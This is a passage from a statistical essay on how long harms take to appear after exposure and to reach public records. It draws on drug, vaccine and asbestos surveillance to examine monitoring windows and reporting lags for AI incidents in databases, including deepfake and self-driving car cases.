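5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the shares stop changing.

By this estimate, about 40% of harms begin within 4 months and 65% within 8, compared with 33% and 67% when the developer has exact dates. Because of the missed survey, the estimate places part of B's harm in the first 4 months. The 2024 medical screening paper *A Bayesian prevalence-incidence mixture model for screening outcomes with misclassification* used this estimator to work out when patients had dropped out, since the records showed only their last visit.

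### How short records and growing use mislead

A larger sample doesn't correct the bias from truncation. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 days, but a monitor can see only delays under 100 days, which make up 39% of cases. The mean of the visible delays is 200 − 100/(e^0.5 − 1), or about 46 days, and it would be about the same in a sample of a million. The 95th percentile of the visible delays is about 94 days, while the true one is 599. A monitor who chose a 94-day window to catch 95% of cases would catch only 37%.

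The same mistake could have shortened quarantine for COVID-19. Charniga and colleagues report an analysis from early 2020 in which adjusting for truncation raised the estimated mean incubation period from 3.49 days to 4.69 days. With the unadjusted estimate, a quarantine meant to capture 99% of cases would have lasted 10 days instead of 14. They also cite simulations of a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, in which ignoring truncation cut the estimated mean by up to half.

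Growing use produces a similar bias. Someone whose harm appears today after a delay t started using the model a time t ago, when fewer people were starting. If the number of new users grows exponentially at a rate λ, the number who started then is e^(−λt) times today's number. The delays in today's cases are therefore distributed in proportion to f(t)e^(−λt), where f(t) is the true distribution of delays, so short delays are overrepresented.

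Suppose the delay between exposure and harm is exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 months, and exposure doubles every year. The delay distribution falls at a rate of 1/12, or 0.083 per month, and growth adds ln(2)/12, or 0.058. Delays among recent cases therefore fall off at 0.141 per month, so their mean is about 7 months. The window that covers 95% of cases appears to be 21 months, when it is actually 36. When use is shrinking, delays appear too long instead, because a larger share of recent cases comes from the many people who started long ago.

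Seaman and colleagues show that the same addition holds for the gamma distribution, a more flexible relative of the exponential. A monitor can estimate only the sum of the two rates from recent delays, so it can't distinguish a fast harm from a fast-growing user base without separate information about growth. In their example, among 304 people in Public Health England's records who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020, the average time from first symptoms to death was 7.1 days. Fitting a gamma distribution gave a mean of 19 days when they estimated the growth rate from the same data, at 0.11 per day, and 36 days when they assumed an earlier published rate of 0.14.

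Truncation and growth partly overlap, since both hide slow cases that started recently. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, complained that none of the published delay estimates they had collected accounted for both. Charniga and colleagues nevertheless advise against correcting for each separately, because this can count the same missing cases twice and make the estimated delay too long. They prefer to group cases by starting date and correct for truncation. Growth then needs no separate correction, because f(d)/F(T − s) compares each case only with others that started at the same time.

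An analyst can also model starting dates and delays together, which counts growth only once. In Seaman and colleagues' comparisons, leaving out such a model reduced precision as much as losing up to a third of the sample. But the extra precision comes entirely from the assumed growth curve, so it is of little use if that curve is wrong.

### The part of the curve that nobody has seen

None of these corrections can recover delays longer than the record. Data truncated at T can identify only F(t)/F(T), the share of cases appearing by T that had already appeared by t. If F(t) were half as large at every point up to T, F(T) would also be half as large, and the ratio would be the same. In the incident database above, the reverse-time method correctly finds that, among latencies of 6 months or less, half are shorter than 6 months. It would give the same answer whether 14-month cases made up 0%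 or 90% of the total.

The analyst therefore has to assume a shape for the rest of the curve to get a 95% window. Under an exponential curve, the monthly risk to users not yet harmed stays constant. Under a Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1, that risk keeps falling, so a few cases take very long to appear. Under a lognormal curve, it rises at first and then falls. The three curves below would look almost alike in a record that covers only delays of up to 12 months.

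| Curve | Share of visible cases within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 9 months | Share of all cases visible, F(12) | 95% window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 12 months | 35% | 62% | 83% | 63% | 36 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.8, scale 37.7 months | 37% | 62% | 83% | 33% | 149 months |
| Lognormal, log-mean 2.65, log-standard deviation 1.5 | 33% | 62% | 84% | 46% | 167 months |

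With a hundred cases, chance alone would move the percentages for the first 3 months by about five points, so we could not use the data to tell the curves apart. Yet the 95% window is 3 years under one curve and about 14 years under another.

The same problem occurs in real data, such as the COVID-19 deaths that Seaman and colleagues studied. Only 2% of deaths in the sample came more than 30 days after the first symptoms. Estimates of the true share from fitted gamma and lognormal curves ranged from 21% to 88%, depending on which curve was used and how epidemic growth was handled. The two types of curve differed much less over the first 31 days.

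A good fit to the observed cases is therefore weak evidence about longer delays. A large group of early users whose delays were all short would be better evidence, provided monitors could have detected longer ones. Even then, Seaman and colleagues caution, a minority might have much longer delays, like patients whom ventilators keep alive for a long time.

Censored data are more informative. The developer with all nine accounts can estimate F(t) itself up to month 12, so it knows that a third of its users were not harmed within 6 months. It still can't tell whether or when those users will be harmed.

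### What epidemiologists recommend

Charniga and colleagues' checklist starts with corrections for interval censoring, which they consider always necessary, and for truncation whenever cases may still be arriving. They recommend fitting several curves, commonly gamma, lognormal and Weibull, and comparing their fit. Before checking a fit visually, an analyst should apply to the fitted curve the same rounding and cut-off that affected the data, because otherwise even the right curve would look wrong.

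They ask researchers to publish results with and without the truncation correction, along with the spread and percentiles of the delay and the uncertainty of every figure. Readers also need to see how case numbers were changing over time, and separate estimates for groups likely to have different delays.

Charniga and colleagues warn that using only the cases with precise dates can introduce its own bias. If cases with vague dates tend to have longer delays, for example, dropping them shortens the estimated delay. Incomplete records are common. In the data Seaman and colleagues started from, only 4.3% of COVID-19 deaths had a recorded date of first symptoms. Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021), in *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, estimated reporting delays from US case records that covered about 30 million cases when other counts had reached 40 million, with almost all of Texas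 missing. Allmendinger and colleagues could date the start of the harm in fewer than half of the AI incidents they studied.

The method that Charniga and colleagues recommend corrects for truncation and for imprecise dates at both ends of the delay. In simulations, it performed poorly when growth was very rapid and delays were long, which could easily happen with a popular new AI model. Current methods also don't fully account for delays that change over time, as they may when the AI model changes.

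### Testing whether observation has lasted long enough

In the invented example, harm eventually reaches everyone. For most real harms, the majority of users will never be affected. Medical statisticians handle this with cure models, which divide a population into people who will never have the event and people who are susceptible to it. In the most common version, the share still without an event at time t is

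S(t) = p + (1 − p)S₀(t)

where p is the share who will never have the event and S₀(t) is the share of susceptible people who have not had it yet. As t grows, S₀(t) falls towards zero and the curve flattens out at p.

A curve can also flatten because the remaining cases are slow. The estimate of p is reliable only with sufficient follow-up, meaning observation long enough to assume that those still without an event will never have one. In the 1990s the statisticians Ross Maller and Xian Zhou defined this strictly, requiring the longest possible observation to be at least as long as the longest possible delay. Their tests measure the gap between the last event and the end of observation, and count the events in a period of equal length just before the last event. If many events occurred in that period and none in the gap, the remaining risk is probably small.

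*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies a later version of the test to 261 leukaemia patients. The event was death, relapse or failure to reach remission. The last event occurred after 4.60 years and the longest observation was 7.28 years, a gap of 2.68 years. The 2.68 years before the last event contained 19 events, more than the 9.41 the test requires, so follow-up is sufficient by this test.

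These tests have serious weaknesses. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, explain that the original test finds follow-up sufficient too often, and that its result can reverse when observation continues. Simulations in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023), which proposes an alternative test, showed that a revised version also does so too often, especially with longer follow-up. The strict definition of sufficient follow-up is also a problem because exponential, Weibull and lognormal curves have no longest possible delay, so no finite period would ever be sufficient under them.

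Yuen and Musta instead use a practical definition, that follow-up is sufficient once the share of susceptible people who would have their event later is below a chosen threshold, such as 1%. Their test assumes that new events only become rarer towards the end of the delay distribution, and the user must choose a time after which events are practically impossible. Given both, a low rate of events at the end of the data limits how many can still occur.

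A test of whether follow-up was long enough was applied to 1,233 breast cancer patients diagnosed in 1992 and observed for up to 29 years. With a 1% tolerance, even 29 years was insufficient. With a 2.5% tolerance, it was sufficient if deaths from the cancer were assumed to practically stop after 30 years, but insufficient if they were assumed to practically stop after 40. Oncologists can base such an assumption on decades of records, but nobody has comparable records for AI models. A second wave of slow harms would also violate the assumption that events only become rarer.

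Other tests start by assuming that follow-up is sufficient and look for evidence against it. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that compares the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve with the plateau of a fitted cure model. In simulations of 500 people, where about 3% of susceptible people had delays longer than the longest observation, the test detected that follow-up was insufficient in only 38% to 50% of runs. Passing such a test is therefore not enough reason to stop monitoring. Yuen and Musta also consider it safer, when in doubt, to start by assuming that follow-up is insufficient, because stopping too early is the more serious mistake.

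Silva-Resende and colleagues also calculate how much longer observation should last. For a Weibull curve with shape a and scale b, the time at which only a share ε of susceptible people are still to have their event is

t = b(−ln ε)^(1/a)

This is a percentile window for p = 1 − ε. Applied to 30,743 prostate cancer patients observed for up to 6.9 years, it gave a window of 16 years for a tolerance of 5% and 27 years for 0.5%. Both figures are far longer than the observation period and depend on the Weibull curve being right. In simulations with short observation and 100 people, few of them susceptible, the estimates averaged 6.8 years when the true requirement was 3.1, and they varied enormously.

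The share at risk and the delays may both differ between groups, so Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, extend the practical test to populations made up of distinct groups. They find that requiring every group to pass separately is too strict and rarely detects sufficient follow-up. For an AI model, occasional users might need longer observation than people who use it all day.

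The quality of observation matters as well as its length. In one of Mudunkotuwa and colleagues' examples, researchers followed 48 transplant patients actively for a year and then relied on routine reports. The full 1.6 years of data gave little support for a cure model, but the first year alone supported one. A developer that surveys users for a year and then waits for complaints could face the same problem.

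All these tests need records of people who were exposed and have not been harmed. A developer could collect such records by following a group of accounts from first use. Public incident databases contain only harms that have already happened, so delay estimates fitted to their AI incidents cannot show what share of users will never be harmed, or whether monitors have waited long enough to find out.

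## How long drugs, vaccines and toxic exposures are watched

Drug regulators, like operators of AI incident databases, learn about most harms from reports of people who have already suffered them. But regulators have collected such reports for decades, and they often know how many people took the drug. Their experience shows how late harms can appear and to what extent the usual monitoring periods are based on evidence rather than habit.

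### Drugs after approval

Most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common*. Rare or slow side effects therefore tend to surface after approval. Downing and colleagues (2017) tracked all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, ending on 28 February 2017. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications. According to Fricker, a reporter for the cancer news site ecancer, they found 123 such events, only three of them withdrawals. Ten years after approval, 30.8% of the drugs had had at least one event, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years.

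The 4.2-year figure covers only the drugs that had an event. It runs from approval to FDA action, so it includes the time patients took to start the drug, the latency, the reporting lag and the agency's deliberations. It is probably also too low, because a drug approved in late 2010 had little more than six years to show a problem. This is right truncation again, with a cut-off set by the date of the study rather than by anything known about the drugs.

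The results also depend on what counts as an event. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier study in which half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and the chance of a boxed warning or withdrawal reached 20% over 25 years. That is a smaller share over a longer period than Downing and colleagues found, but the study cited in the review left out safety communications. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence. Of these, 69.2% had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of the actions were new "warnings and precautions", a milder label change that Downing and colleagues did not count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs had a boxed warning, a safety communication or a withdrawal.

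### Estimating onset from drug-reaction reports

Researchers need the dates of individual cases to find out how long side effects take to appear. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, used 64 French reports of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, in patients who took anti-TNF drugs for conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis. The first of these drugs went on sale in 1999, and the reports ended in February 2010. The patient who started earliest had been exposed for 529 weeks, so the data could not contain a longer delay.

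Leroy and colleagues fitted three curves, with and without a correction for truncation. The last column of the table follows from the parameters they estimated.

| Curve | Mean delay, uncorrected | Mean delay, corrected (95% confidence interval) | Share of cases within 529 weeks | 95% window, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 135 weeks | 193 weeks (150 to 432) | 98% | 9 years |
| Log-logistic | 171 weeks | 567 weeks (207 to 1.8 trillion) | 76% | 32 years |
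| Exponential | 135 weeks | 581 weeks (264 to 7,528) | 60% | 33 years |

The Weibull curve fitted best and needed the smallest correction, 58 weeks, but even that lengthens the mean delay by 43% and the 95% window from about 6 years to 9. Under the other two curves, the correction more than triples the mean. If the log-logistic curve is right, the upper limit on the mean delay is 1.8 trillion weeks, so the 64 reports are not enough to give a useful limit.

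The correction assumes that doctors are equally likely to report early and late cases. Leroy and colleagues think this is reasonable for lymphoma, though they acknowledge that reporting can vary with the time since exposure. If doctors are less likely to suspect a drug that the patient started years ago, even the corrected delays are too short.

Some researchers instead deal with truncation by using a conventional cutoff. *Spectrum of psychiatric adverse reactions to cyclin‐dependent kinases 4/6 inhibitors*, a study of reports about a group of cancer drugs, limits its analysis to the first 365 days of treatment. This makes cases easier to compare, but it can't show how many reactions take longer than a year to appear.

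### Why vaccine researchers look at about six weeks

People take many drugs every day for years, but they usually receive a vaccine once or a few times. Vaccine researchers can therefore set a risk window, the period after a dose in which an illness that begins counts as possibly caused by the vaccine. The first four windows below come from US compensation rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the *Vaccine Injury Table* and the *Covered Countermeasures Injury Tables*. The others come from safety studies: *Kawasaki disease and 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccination among young children*, *Safety study of live, oral human rotavirus vaccine* and, for a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), *Meta‐analysis of the risk of autoimmune thyroiditis, Guillain‐Barré syndrome*.

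| Possible harm | Vaccine | Window | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction | Tetanus | Up to 4 hours | Compensation rules |
| Shoulder injury | Tetanus | Up to 48 hours | Compensation rules |
| Brachial neuritis, a nerve inflammation in the arm | Tetanus | 2 to 28 days | Compensation rules |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, an immune attack on the nerves | 2009 H1N1 influenza | 3 to 42 days | Compensation rules |
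| Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of blood vessels | Pneumococcal | 1 to 28 days, with 42 as a check | Short gaps between cases in siblings |
| Intussusception, a folding of the bowel into itself | Rotavirus | 0 to 59 days | Usual gap between doses, and earlier trials |
| Autoimmune thyroid disease, inflammatory bowel disease | HPV | 2 years | Gradual onset |

In October 2020, the FDA asked developers of COVID-19 vaccines for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose. *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020) explains that the agency chose this period because harms plausibly linked to vaccination generally start within six weeks, which leaves doctors about two weeks to notice and evaluate them. For a full licence, the FDA generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up.

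One argument for six weeks is that the immune system finishes building its response to a vaccine in about that time, as the vaccinologist Inci Yildirim explains in National Geographic's *Vaccines are highly unlikely to cause side effects*. The mRNA in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines is gone within a day or so. The other argument comes from past data. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Two-Month Safety Window For COVID Vaccines Based On Adverse Events*, Moncef Slaoui, the chief scientist of the US vaccine programme, cited an FDA analysis in which 90% of vaccine-related harms occurred within 42 days.

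The past data are less independent than they seem. They can include only illnesses that someone had already linked to a vaccine, and an illness that starts after five months is harder to link than one that starts after five days. Krause and Gruber support the six-week figure by citing the injury table that the government uses to decide who receives compensation. Some of its entries extrapolate from one vaccine to another. For example, the government added Guillain-Barré syndrome to the table for seasonal influenza vaccines because studies had linked the syndrome to the 1976 swine flu vaccine and the 2009 H1N1 vaccine (Federal Register, 2017).

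The FDA did not treat two months of follow-up as proof of safety. In *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020), Peter Marks, who ran the agency's vaccine centre, calls the period "not perfect" and says that surveillance would continue after the vaccines were in use. He expected at least 3,000 people to have passed the two-month mark. If none of 3,000 people has a certain side effect, then by the rule of three it could still affect up to one person in 1,000.

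### A harm that six weeks would have missed

More than 30 million Europeans received Pandemrix, a vaccine against the 2009 H1N1 influenza. In late December 2009, a seven-year-old Finnish boy who had received it saw doctors about sudden daytime sleepiness. In February they diagnosed narcolepsy, a chronic sleep disorder that is very rare in young children. By August 2010 Finland had up to fourteen such cases and stopped using the vaccine.

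*Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy* (Partinen, Saarenpää-Heikkilä and colleagues, 2012) reports 54 narcolepsy diagnoses in Finns under 17 in 2010, compared with about three a year previously. Fifty of the 54 children had received the Pandemrix vaccine, and their symptoms began up to 242 days after vaccination. The paper gives the median delay as 42 days in one place and 38 in another, so roughly half of the cases began after six weeks. Diagnosis took at least another 45 days, so a monitor counting diagnoses would have found none of the 50 cases six weeks after vaccination.

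Monitoring can also miss a harm because it is not on the watch list or because too few people are studied. *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence* (Nohynek, Jokinen et al., 2012) reports that narcolepsy was not among the events that the European Medicines Agency had encouraged countries to watch. It estimates one extra case for every 16,000 vaccinated people aged 4 to 19. At that rate, a trial with 3,000 vaccinated children would on average have produced 0.2 extra cases, so it would probably have missed the harm however long it lasted. Finland found the harm because it had just vaccinated most of its children and an alert doctor noticed an illness that almost never occurs at that age.

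In *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England*, Stowe, Andrews and colleagues (2020) studied 242 patients from three sleep centres eight years after the vaccinations. They found a raised risk only for narcolepsy that began within 12 months of vaccination (odds ratio 6.65), and the risk was highest in the first six months. Monitoring had to last much longer than this 12-month risk window, because the median vaccinated patient was diagnosed 1.49 years after falling ill. If that median also holds for children who fell ill in the twelfth month, only half of them would have had a diagnosis two and a half years after vaccination. With the late diagnoses included, Stowe and colleagues estimated one extra case per 34,500 doses, compared with about one per 53,000 in an English study from 2011.

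### Fifteen years for gene therapy

Some gene therapies use a modified virus, called a vector, to insert a gene into a patient's DNA. The inserted gene can activate a nearby gene that promotes cancer, and the altered cells may survive for decades. FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020) recommends following trial participants for 15 years if the vector inserts itself into DNA. It recommends up to 15 years for genome editing and for vectors that can lie dormant, and up to 5 years for adeno-associated virus vectors, which rarely insert themselves.

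Whether a product needs long follow-up depends on how it works. Developers answer a series of questions about whether the product edits the genome, persists in the body, inserts itself into DNA or can reactivate after lying dormant. If the answers indicate a low risk, the FDA does not recommend long-term follow-up.

The mechanism explains why follow-up should last years instead of weeks, but not why it should last 15 years instead of 12 or 20. The FDA first recommended 15 years in 2006, after long discussions, including three meetings of its advisers in 2000 and 2001. Those meetings came before doctors discovered the first leukaemia caused by an inserted gene, in a French trial in 2002. Leukaemias have since occurred in more than one trial. These cases confirm that the worry was justified, but they don't establish what share of such harms would appear within 15 years.

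Monitoring also becomes less thorough over time. The FDA recommends yearly physical examinations for the first five years, but afterwards a yearly phone call or questionnaire can be enough. The chance of detecting a cancer may therefore fall just when the slowest ones would appear. A developer can ask to stop early if tests no longer find the vector in patients. Monitoring then ends when exposure ends, which is easier to defend than stopping after a round number of years.

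### Diethylstilbestrol and asbestos

From the 1940s, doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight women aged 15 to 22 with a vaginal cancer that doctors had rarely seen in anyone so young. The mothers of seven had taken DES while pregnant with them, but none of the mothers of 32 comparison women had. Later that year the FDA told doctors to stop prescribing the drug in pregnancy.

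Nobody had set a monitoring period that could have caught this. A study that followed the mothers through pregnancy and examined their babies would have found no cancer. Even ten years of follow-up would have been too short, and a study of the mothers alone would have missed the cancer because it occurred in their daughters. It affected roughly one exposed daughter in 1,000. Doctors noticed it quickly once the daughters reached their late teens, but only because it was so unusual. If DES had instead caused a small increase in a common cancer, eight cases would not have attracted attention.

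Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen, usually 20 to 50 years after first exposure. Epidemiologists often model the yearly risk as rising with about the third power of the time since first exposure, so the total number of cases grows with about the fourth power, ignoring deaths from other causes. In this model, 0.4% of the cases that appear within 40 years appear in the first 10 years ((10/40)⁴), about 6% within 20 years and 32% within 30. Because the yearly risk keeps rising for decades, Yuen and Musta's test for sufficient follow-up would be unreliable for asbestos workers.

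British employers must keep the health records of workers exposed to asbestos for at least 40 years, a period based on past data. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, and more than 2,000 people a year were still dying of mesothelioma over two decades later.

### Four conditions for a defensible window

A monitoring window based on biology is defensible if the harm's onset can be dated, a known mechanism limits how long after exposure it can appear, the product is stable and its users can be counted, and there is an unexposed group for comparison. Anaphylaxis after a vaccine meets all four conditions. Many other medical harms do not, and AI harms will often meet fewer of them.

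The onset of narcolepsy can be hard to date. Nohynek and colleagues could have used the date when the family remembered the sleepiness starting, the first contact with health care, the referral to a specialist or the diagnosis. They chose the first contact with health care because parents who had heard about the vaccine might misremember the start. After the press picked up the story in August 2010, the average time from referral to diagnosis fell from 122 days to 42, so publicity changed the apparent delay. Stowe and colleagues tried the earliest and latest plausible onset for each patient, and the odds ratio for the first 12 months ranged from 3.30 to 8.33. AI-assisted fraud is easier to date because bank statements record the transactions, but growing reliance on a chatbot is as hard to date as narcolepsy and has no equivalent of the sleep test to confirm it.

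Researchers can use a mechanism to put a limit on the delay only if they know the mechanism. They began working out how Pandemrix might cause narcolepsy after cases had appeared, and *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later* still finds the evidence too weak for definitive conclusions. In 2009 the general argument about the immune system would have supported a limit of six weeks. That argument fails when the exposure stays in the body, as asbestos fibres do. Some AI harms have a natural limit, such as a mistake in a contract that expires after a year. For most others, nobody has a theory that rules out a long delay.

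The product must also stay the same, and monitors must know who received it and when. Finland came close, with electronic records of single doses given to 688,566 of the 915,854 children in the study. *Antigenic Differences between AS03 Adjuvanted Influenza A (H1N1) Pandemic Vaccines* reports differences in the viral material of vaccines that target the same virus and contain the same immune-boosting additive. Stowe and colleagues note that studies have linked narcolepsy to Pandemrix but not to other pandemic or seasonal vaccines. Finding no harm from one of those other vaccines would therefore have been poor evidence that Pandemrix was safe. Similarly, monitoring results for an AI model may not apply after the developer updates it under the same name. If the model's weights can be downloaded, nobody can count its users.

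The comparison group mattered most in Finland because influenza was spreading during the vaccinations and could have caused the narcolepsy. The study's 227,288 unvaccinated children lived through the same epidemic. One of them developed narcolepsy between the start of vaccination and mid-August 2010, compared with about 21 expected at the rate among vaccinated children. If Finland had vaccinated every child, researchers could have compared the cases only with earlier years, and it would have been harder to separate the vaccine's effect from the virus's.

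Trials can easily lose their comparison groups. Krause and Gruber urged developers not to vaccinate the placebo groups in COVID-19 trials as soon as a vaccine received emergency authorisation, because this would end the comparison. Some studies instead compare each person's risk during a set window after exposure with the same person's risk at another time. This removes the effect of differences between people, but if the window is too short, late cases fall into the comparison period and make the product look safer than it is.

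An AI developer could create a comparison group by releasing a feature to randomly chosen accounts first. Otherwise, monitors must compare users with people who chose not to use the model, who may differ from them in age, work or health. Even non-users are exposed to effects on a whole labour market, because they compete for work with people and firms that use AI.

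## Delays measured in AI incident databases

Two studies from 2026 measured the reporting lag, which is how long AI incidents take to reach a public record. Neither measured the latency. Their median lags range from 1 to 117 days, partly because the studies cover different kinds of harm and partly because they count up to different dates.

### From the start of harm to the database date

Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about a type of AI risk before it caused harm, so they needed the date each harm began. They used a language model to extract a start date, where possible, from each incident record and the articles it cites. The median gap of 117 days mentioned earlier comes from these dates, and the middle half of the cases fell between 5 and 485 days.

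If the same pattern held for a new model, a monitor who searched the databases exactly one year after its release would find between half and three-quarters of the incidents that began on release day and will eventually be listed. The monitor would find only about half of those that began in the eighth month.

The lag was long enough to affect the study's results. When Allmendinger and colleagues used the database date for every incident instead, 106 more incidents appeared to follow a warning to investors. In those cases, the company had issued the warning after the harm began but before the database date.

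The 117 days are only a rough guide to when a monitor could have learned of a harm, because the date in a database is often not the date someone entered the incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to date an incident by the harmful event if they can. If they can't, they should use, in order of preference, the first known harm, the date of a lawsuit or investigation, the first public report, or the publication date of the main source. A 2021 incident that a volunteer submits in 2026 should therefore carry a 2021 date, and its lag will look close to zero. The AI Incident Database also has a creation date for each incident, which would give a better measure of the full lag, but neither study used it.

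Other features of the data make the gap look too long. When the sources gave only a month or a year for the start of the harm, Allmendinger and colleagues used the first day of that period. If incidents are spread evenly over a year, this adds an average of about six months to the gap for cases dated only by year. The OECD's monitor, which supplied 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents, groups news articles within a rolling four-day window. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, it may therefore count a later article about the same event as a new incident. Allmendinger and colleagues merged duplicates, but any they missed would have a late date.

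More than half of the incidents had no start date, so the median excludes them. They may include many of the slowest cases, since a harm that develops gradually is harder to date than a car crash.

### From the incident to the news article

Abraham and colleagues used only the AI Incident Database, which links each incident to the news articles and other reports about it. They defined the lag as the time from the incident date to the date of a report. They wanted to correct the counts for recent months, which look too low because some reports have not appeared yet.

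For autonomous vehicles they had 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with 565 reports. The mean lag was 170 days. A lognormal curve fitted better than an exponential or a Weibull curve, with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59 for the logarithm of the lag in days. As with the incubation period of COVID-19, any percentile follows from

t = exp(2.84 + 2.59z)

For the median, z is 0 and the lag is exp(2.84), or about 17 days. For the 95th percentile, z is 1.645 and the lag is exp(7.10), or about 1,213 days. The 95th percentile is 71 times the median, whereas for COVID-19 it was twice the median. The last column of the table shows how the same curve changes if all lags over five years are removed.

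| Share of lags | Fitted curve | Fitted curve without lags over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 days | 15 days |
| 75% | 98 days | 79 days |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 10 months |
| 95% | 3.3 years | 20 months |
| 99% | 19 years | 3.7 years |

The 19-year figure is an extrapolation, because the oldest incident in the data dates from 2014. But even the fitted curve's 95th percentile is far longer than the six-month window that Abraham and colleagues used. They corrected the counts only within that window and treated older months as complete, because 95% of the lags in their data were shorter than six months. On the fitted curve, only about 82% of lags are under 180 days.

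### Why the curve and the six-month window disagree

Before calculating the window, Abraham and colleagues dropped negative lags and lags over five years, which together typically made up 8 to 13% of the records. This shortens the window, but it can't explain the whole difference if the fitted curve is accurate. Only 3.6% of the lags on the curve exceed five years, and without them the 95th percentile is still 20 months.

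However, the curve may be inaccurate. A lognormal curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so many articles published within a day or two of a crash widen it in both directions, which lengthens the upper tail even if few real lags fall there.

The vehicle figures also don't separate first reports of an incident from later ones, and may include both. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that articles about an incident often appear months or even years later, when journalists turn from news to analysis and trends. The vehicle incidents have an average of 7.5 reports each. If the first article about a crash appears the next day and another mentions it four years later, the four-year lag reflects journalists' continued interest in a crash that was already public. A monitor who wants to know when a harm would first become visible needs the lag to the first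 report.

Both figures may be roughly right. If every dropped record had a lag over five years, the six-month window would cover 95% of the remaining 87 to 92%, or 83 to 87% of all lags, which is close to the curve's 82%. In that case most reports would appear within six months, few over the next several years, and a second group after more than five years. But some of the dropped records had negative lags, and we don't know how many, so we can't tell whether this happened.

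The mean of 170 days and the six-month window probably come from different selections of the data. The mean matches neither the full curve, which has a mean of about 490 days, nor the curve without lags over five years, which has a mean of about 110. If half of the lags were under 17 days, 95% were under six months and none exceeded five years, the mean could be at most about 182 days. It could reach 170 only if almost every lag were as long as those limits allow.

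The six-month figure may be good enough for correcting recent monthly counts. It is a poor choice for deciding when a lack of reports becomes reassuring, because Abraham and colleagues removed the slowest cases before calculating it.

### Deepfakes

The same study covers 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, with 1,114 reports. For incidents after 2021, the median lag was 1 day, the mean was 17 days, and 97.7% entered the record within four months. Incidents before 2019 often had lags of several years because people found them in retrospect.

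A short lag is plausible for a fake video of a politician, because its maker wants many people to see it. But the way editors choose dates may also make the recorded lag shorter than the real one. If nobody knows when a video first circulated, Atherton and McGregor tell editors in their guide to use the date of the first public report, which makes the recorded lag zero or close to it. The guide dates from October 2026, a year after Abraham and colleagues collected their data, so this explanation holds only if editors were already following similar rules.

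Right truncation also shortens the measured lags. The data run only to 13 October 2025, so an incident from September could have a lag of six weeks at most. Recent incidents also make up a large share of the total. The database gained about 13 deepfake incidents a month between February and September 2025, compared with fewer than one a month in 2022.

The one-day median covers only deepfakes that attracted publicity. A company that pays a fraudster after a call with a cloned voice may keep quiet about it. If it does, the case is never recorded and its lag can't be measured.

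The large drop in lags since 2019 makes these figures hard to reuse. A curve fitted to early deepfakes would have been badly wrong for later ones, and the current lag could rise again if journalists lose interest. Abraham and colleagues suggest future statistical models should let the delay distribution change over time.

### A check against mandatory reports

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report collisions to the state within ten days and disclose their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues could therefore compare the AI Incident Database with a record that doesn't depend on press interest. They say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

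The database contained at most 4 vehicle incidents in any month, while California received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant. A steady reporting delay of up to six months therefore doesn't explain the mismatch. Lags that vary between a day and several years could still contribute, because shifting every report by the same amount would not correct for them.

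The researchers also sorted each month into a phase, such as "Rapid Expansion", by applying the same rules to both series. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Most of the disagreement came from the 46 months, out of 85, in which the database had no incidents. California received at least one collision report in every one of the 85 months.

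Press coverage can rise while harm falls, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. Its collisions in the Californian data fell from between 6 and 8 a month to almost none. But the risk measured in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over the following six months because of the press coverage, though the rise was not statistically significant.

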